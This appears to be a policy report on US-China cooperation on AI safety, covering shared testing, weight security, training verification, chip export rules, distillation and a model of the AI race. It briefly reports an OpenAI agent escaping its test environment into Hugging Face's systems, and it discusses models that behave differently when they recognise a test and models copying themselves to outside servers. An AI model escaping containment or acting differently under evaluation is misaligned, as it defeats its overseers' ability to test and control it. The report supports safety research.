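
This is the easiest of the five candidates to start, and the incident channel agreed in September needs something like it. A recent case involved technology from both countries. Xiao recounts that an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model from Z.ai to help contain it. The main difficulty is political, since governments often use international standards to favour their own companies.

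### Methods for testing models

Shared testing methods would let one country understand and build on the other's results. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by China Daily, suggests working on the problem of models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and on building sandboxes (closed test environments) that reliably contain a model. Both countries need such methods, and neither gains much if the other fails to develop them.

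The leak risk comes mostly from elicitation, the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. Telling earlier models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A tester who shares a new technique of this kind also gives the recipient a way to improve its own models.

Guest and Williams prefer tests of evasion to tests of offensive ability. A test of evasion might check whether a model can copy itself to an outside server. A rival would struggle to weaponize a model's tendency to escape its developers. The distinction is imperfect, because a good test of whether a model can act alone also helps anyone who wants to build a more independent agent.

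Software for running tests is safer to share than the tests themselves. Britain's AI safety institute and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation have both built such software, and an international network of safety institutes has used it in a joint exercise. The US and British institutes have also tested an OpenAI model together before its release. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to do the same soon, because it would give each side privileged access to the other's models. A more realistic start is the working group that the Center for American Progress proposed in September 2026, in which the two governments would tell each other how they use testing.

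### Tests for biological and cyber misuse

Each country benefits if the other's models refuse to help terrorists and criminals. Kyle Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker picks the least restricted model from either country (Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, May 2026). If American models refused to help design a virus but a Chinese model helped, the American safeguards would achieve little.

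These are also the most dangerous tests to share. A good set of questions about making a pathogen more infectious shows which steps matter, and sharing the answer key is even more dangerous. A realistic test of attacks on an electricity grid might need details of the grid. Guest and Williams point out that a government may even prefer its rival to be bad at measuring offensive abilities, since poorly measured abilities are harder to plan around.

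The two sides could share conclusions without sharing their test questions. For example, they could agree that a developer must add safeguards if its model helps novices complete a specified laboratory task, and then each could write its own test. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers have also built early versions of secure systems that test a model while keeping the test data private. Officials would still have to agree on the threshold, and the document study suggests that in 2024 they were not yet addressing the same question.

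### Protecting model weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them has most of what they need to run it. Both countries worry about theft. Biden's order required American developers of powerful models to report how they protected their weights, and the Chinese technology company Tencent has published advice on preventing leaks from inside a company. A common standard would make it harder for criminals to steal a model from whichever company had weaker security.

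A description of an AI company's defences can also help thieves, and American officials regard China as one of the most likely thieves. The United States and China could still agree on general security requirements, as countries have done for encryption equipment through the International Organization for Standardization. Each side would then build its own system and keep the design secret. Inspectors could check that a company meets the standard without receiving the model's weights, much as nuclear inspectors check materials.

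Such a standard would probably protect American companies more than Chinese ones. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) observe in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that almost all Chinese models are open, so anyone can download their weights without stealing them. They suggest studying how to keep safeguards working after a model's release, which is an unsolved problem for American open models too.

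### Verifying a promise about training

Verification would let governments make promises without having to trust each other. It could also expose secrets, because an inspector in a data centre may see its security systems. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors of limited resolution.

A method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 checks how a developer trained a model. It uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. The version below combines the description in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) with checks on total computing from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

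1. The developer declares a training run, including its code, its data and the computing power it used.
2. During training, software on the chips regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and sends its hash to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer keeps the snapshot but cannot change it later without being caught.
3. Inspectors examine the logs of a random sample of chips.
4. They choose random stretches of the training run and repeat them on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. Starting from one snapshot and using the declared data, they should arrive at something very close to the next.
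5. They add up all the declared work and compare it with what the data centre's chips could have done, using evidence such as power meters. A gap suggests secret work.

The fourth step requires repeating only part of the run. If a developer had faked 5% of the stretches, and repeating a fake always exposed it, checking 60 stretches at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one fake.

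The fifth step catches work that the developer never declared. Suppose two governments agree to require safety tests for any training run that uses more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A company has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²³ a day in total. It declares 100 days of training, or 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within the limit. If the power meters show 150 days of work, the company may have used 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations and broken the rule.

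Nobody can yet do all this reliably. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes the method as needing further research, and inspectors would need tests to detect data designed to fool the repeated runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, which would remove the need for a processor that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Using inspections could let the two governments start sooner, but they would have to admit each other's inspectors, a large concession for governments that restrict each other's students.

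### Whether a government could fake compliance

A government determined to cheat could falsify its records, tamper with the inspection equipment or train its model somewhere else. Tampering is a particular worry if the two countries design the equipment together, because either could hide a backdoor in it. They already suspect each other of hiding backdoors. Xiao reports that a Chinese government database accused Anthropic's Claude of containing one, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

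Bucknall and colleagues would develop the equipment in the open and pay large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Baker and colleagues would also use six independent checks: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. A cheat would have to defeat all of them at once. The last three need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret data centre could face an espionage charge unless the agreement protected such reports.

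Hidden data centres are the weakest point in verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites and other methods can detect most sites with the equivalent of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, largely because of their cooling equipment. But if the owner tries to conceal a site, nobody can rule out one with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Ownership records can't rule it out either, because on the order of a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips may remain untraced.

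A hidden site with 10,000 chips like those in the example would exceed the agreed limit in about 145 days, and one with 100,000 would exceed it in about two weeks. The objection therefore holds for a strict limit on training. Several checks would make cheating expensive and risky, but they could not rule it out.

Most of the work in this section does not depend on the other side's compliance. MacCarthy and Schonander want "parallel" exchanges, a term they take from Sheehan, in which each government adopts a safety measure because it judges the measure worthwhile. If China shares a test for dangerous behaviour, American engineers can try it on their own models and discard it if it is useless. China gains little by lying about whether it uses the test too. Compliance does matter when caution would make a country lose its lead, because that country then needs to know that its rival is being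 equally cautious.

### What the experts would put on the agenda

Xiao, of Tsinghua University, would divide official talks into three parts. The first is misuse by non-state actors, including "negative lists" of cyber activities that both sides consider unacceptable. The second is malfunctions, for which a joint technical group would meet regularly to discuss testing and incident reports. The third, which Xiao expects to be the least politically sensitive, covers wider effects on society, such as the protection of children.

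Xiao considers misuse the most promising subject for early cooperation, but tests for misuse are the most dangerous to share. Chan proposes non-binding safety guidelines, an emergency line, and limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, including examples of prompts. Guidelines reveal little, but sharing prompts carries the same danger as sharing tests, because a prompt that defeated one company's safeguards might defeat another's. The companies would have to fix the weakness before their governments shared the prompt.

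Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposes assessing risks that cross borders, such as deepfakes and agents that escape control. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets out three principles for exchanges: they should be reciprocal, keep to high-risk subjects and remain open to developing countries. The third principle conflicts with secrecy, because a test for biological misuse becomes harder to protect as more countries receive it.

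MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the list shorter by leaving out export controls, restrictions on open models and Chinese access to American models. Anthropic has already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use its Mythos model. Cai agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that safety talks should not become a way to restrict China's open models, which removes one likely dispute. But China has wanted to discuss chips since Geneva and is unlikely to drop the subject just because American experts call it a separate matter.

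Even a modest agenda needs people to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process". Xiao sees a similar gap in both countries, where governments have the authority but much of the expertise is in companies and universities.

The two sides also disagree about whether they need to trust each other before they cooperate. Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western security policy relies on rules and openness to build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more often treat trust as a precondition for cooperation. She thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify limited technical work even without trust. At a minimum, she asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions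 just before they meet.

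## Chip controls, copied models and the AI race

In autumn 2026, Washington twice did what Xiao asks both governments not to do. On September 8, twelve days before the talks in New York, it accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models on a large scale. On November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, new American limits on AI chips took effect. Chip controls give Chinese developers a reason to learn from American models, and Washington then cites this when it threatens further restrictions.

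### Where the two countries stand

The United States' lead over China is much larger in computing power than in model quality. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards Malaysia's share.

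China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called October's 3% gap between the two countries' best models the smallest on record. The gap has probably widened since then, because in November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch's index of general capability, five points above the previous record.

Such scores are hard to convert into a time lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that in cybersecurity the best open model performs about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Because the best open models are Chinese, this gap roughly indicates how far China trails in that field, though Chinese companies may have stronger unreleased models.

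### Chips and rented computing

American companies need a licence to sell their most advanced AI chips to China. The US government introduced these controls in October 2022 and has since tightened and loosened them. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Officials used to presume they would refuse a licence, but they now decide case by case if the seller certifies that American buyers have enough chips and an independent American tester has checked the goods.

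Chinese companies have also looked for chips outside China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) reported that this decision may have let Chinese companies buy advanced Nvidia chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with guidance that a company with its headquarters or parent in China needs a licence wherever it operates. BIS (2026) said this requirement predated the abandoned rule.

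A developer can rent time on someone else's chips instead of buying its own. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule of November 19 deals with this. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, compared with the tens of thousands of chips that leading developers use to train their models.

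The rule counts chips at separate sites together if an operator runs the sites as one linked system. An operator renting 500 H200s in Indonesia and 300 in Brazil to the same Chinese company would exceed the threshold if the two sites were linked, although neither reaches it alone. The rule also covers an operator that buys chips for other customers and later reassigns them to Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

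There is no good public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The best clue comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 Business Times report that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented computing power abroad. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a company facing new controls may have reason to exaggerate the harm. But if the estimate is roughly right, rented chips matter a great deal to one of China's best developers.

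Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. That would still be enough for one company to train a leading model.

Smuggled and rented chips do not stay useful for long. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a developer that cannot keep adding chips soon falls behind. The controls can therefore slow China down even if it keeps all the chips it already has.

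### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. It appeals to Chinese developers because it saves computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer can ask an American model one expensive question, keep the answer and train on it many times. The Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

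Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a second OpenAI model to translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers later used OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller models on them. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to bring cheap AI to factories but do not direct companies to copy American models.

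Distillation is legal and common in many countries. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, so a Chinese developer that uses outputs this way may break a contract without breaking a law.

In a joint advisory in September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say that the companies used intermediaries to hide their identities, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

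Some of the dates in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its V3 and R1 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before any of those three American models existed, so they could have contributed only to later versions of V3 and R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until September 2025, after the period the agencies describe. The accusation may still be true, but the document is a poor guide to how DeepSeek first caught up.

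"Billions of tokens" would also be a small share of V3's training data. DeepSeek reported training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion would be less than 0.1%. But developers usually add distilled examples late in training, to teach skills such as reasoning and coding, and a few thousand good ones can make a difference at that stage. The number of tokens therefore does not measure how much distillation contributed.

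An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people who know Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a developer still needs advanced chips to train on that model's outputs. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too much could leave Chinese developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

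### Open models and papers

American export controls do not stop a developer from publishing a model or a paper. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of some model weights, though not openly published ones, and the November rule formally abolished that control too. Published technology moves in both directions, since Chinese researchers build on Meta's Llama and American companies can download Chinese models. The Shanghai and Alibaba researchers have even published their distillation methods.

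Open models can also spread dangerous capabilities. Epoch's researchers asked GLM 5.3, an open model from Z.AI, to attack recent versions of the Firefox browser. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download the model, so this is as much a problem for Beijing as for Washington.

Nobody has measured how much China's progress owes to open publication, and doing so would be difficult because reading a paper leaves no trace. *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* (Mazarr, 2026) lists foreign collaboration and study abroad among seven sources of China's strength in technology, along with others such as state funding, a huge skilled workforce and a third of the world's manufacturing. Mazarr doesn't rank them, but most of the list would remain if every exchange with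 the United States stopped.

### Controls and accusations in the talks

The two governments discussed distillation before they argued about it in public. American Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of Chinese developers' practices could amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against real theft but made no firm commitment.

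The tone worsened later that month, when Washington threatened sanctions and Beijing replied that American companies trained their models on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). After the September accusation, China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and said that some American companies had admitted distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese companies, but said in the same statement that China was still willing to hold the AI dialogue on the basis of equality and mutual benefit.

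China did take part in the New York talks eleven days later, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on the day the chip rule took effect. So far, these disputes have not made China refuse to talk. They may even give Beijing a reason to keep talking, because the talks are a chance to argue for looser controls or against new ones. But the disputes also support many Chinese specialists' suspicion that Washington talks about safety in order to stay ahead.

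It is harder to say whether Washington is using the controls as leverage in negotiations. Neither government has announced a deal in which Washington eases them in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. BIS (2026) said that the November rule would stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions. It also said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Five days before the announcement, Bessent said in New York that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", The Straits Times reported.

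As Treasury secretary, Bessent is involved in both the chip rule and the AI talks. There is also time to bargain, because the public can comment on the rule until January 19 and existing data centres have until February to get licences. Bessent may not intend to bargain, but Chinese negotiators have reason to think that other controls are negotiable, because Washington allowed H200 sales amid a trade truce. If they do think so, they are likely to withhold concessions on AI safety until Washington offers chips.

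### A model of the race

When American and Chinese officials discuss AI, each side learns something about the other's capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to argue that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *μ*. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

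With two teams, *μ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, both teams choose a safety level of *μ*/*en* = 0.75 if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* = 0.75 to the team, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now one percentage point higher, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount. Neither team therefore has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

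If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2, so stronger teams take more precautions. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both teams know everything, the leader's safety depends on how close its rival is. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2 and the rival's is 1.1. The rival could score 1.1 by dropping all precautions, so the leader must cut its own safety to 0.1 to match it, which makes a disaster 90% likely. If the rival's capability were only 0.4, the leader could keep its safety at 0.8. Over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is 52%.

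| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 52% | 30% |

In this example, most of the added danger comes from a team learning its own capability. Learning the rival's as well raises the chance of disaster by only two percentage points when enmity is 1, and slightly lowers it when enmity is 0.5. Governments and companies already know a good deal about their own AI, so the first row no longer describes their situation. Enmity matters much more than knowledge of the rival. If talks revealed each side's capability but halved the enmity between them, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 30%.

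Several of the model's assumptions do not hold for the United States and China. For example, the model's teams cannot make agreements, but governments can. The two countries could commit to a minimum level of safety testing, although each would need a way to verify that the other was complying. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that coordination could let teams escape the race to the bottom.

The model also treats each team's capability as independent of the others'. Distillation breaks this assumption, because a Chinese developer that learns from American models improves when those models do. The racers are mostly companies, and several are in the same country. With five teams instead of two and enmity still at 1, the chance of disaster in the model rises to between 70% and 75%, whatever the teams know. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself stop American companies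 from racing each other.

Finally, the model has one finish line, and the first team to cross it takes the prize. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) rejects this picture and compares the contest to a marathon, won by the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy. If that is right, a country loses much less by arriving a few months late and has less reason to skip precautions.

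### Whether dialogue changes the race

Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that analysts have studied AGI's likely path more carefully than its effect on US-China competition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects experts' papers on whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before anyone has AGI.

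In an August 2025 paper, RAND argued that dialogue can help. It expected tensions to rise if either or both countries achieve AGI, partly because AGI might produce "wonder weapons" that overwhelm a rival's intelligence systems and cyber defences. But fear of such weapons also gives both governments an incentive to reduce the risk. RAND argued that some cooperation would probably leave both countries better off, but that it will not happen without careful diplomacy.

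Other researchers find the opposite incentives. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models a race in which each side has reason to speed up. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the US and Chinese economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but that in a game played only once, each country does best by sabotaging the other.

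A simple example with invented numbers shows the problem. If both countries slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, and talks alone don't change these numbers. But suppose the two governments sign an agreement under which a country that races loses 2, for instance through sanctions. Racing then brings 2 instead of 3 if the other country slows down, and 0 instead of 1 if it races, so both do better to slow down. On this view, talks have no effect on the race until they produce an enforceable agreement. Governments that face this choice repeatedly can also cooperate for as long as the other does and retaliate if it stops.

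The events of 2026 so far do not support sceptics' fear that dialogue does harm by giving China time. Gallagher objects in general that constant efforts at dialogue invite aggression. Applied to AI, the concern is that Washington might delay new controls to protect the talks while Chinese developers catch up. But Washington tightened its chip rules in May, about ten days after the two governments announced the dialogue, and again in November. The talks have not slowed American developers either, since neither government has asked any company to wait.

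American developers have raised that possibility themselves. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but opposed a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

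The usual objection to slowing AI development is that China would not slow down too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China develops itself from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and other means. They want American companies to pace themselves even if China signs no agreement.

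Suppose the American lead is six months and American companies pause development for three months. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, they would cut the lead to three months. If half of their progress depended on new American models, they would gain only a month and a half. They might gain more at first, because they could still learn from models already on the market. This gives Washington a reason to limit distillation before it asks its own companies to wait, although the threat of such limits also led Beijing to promise countermeasures.
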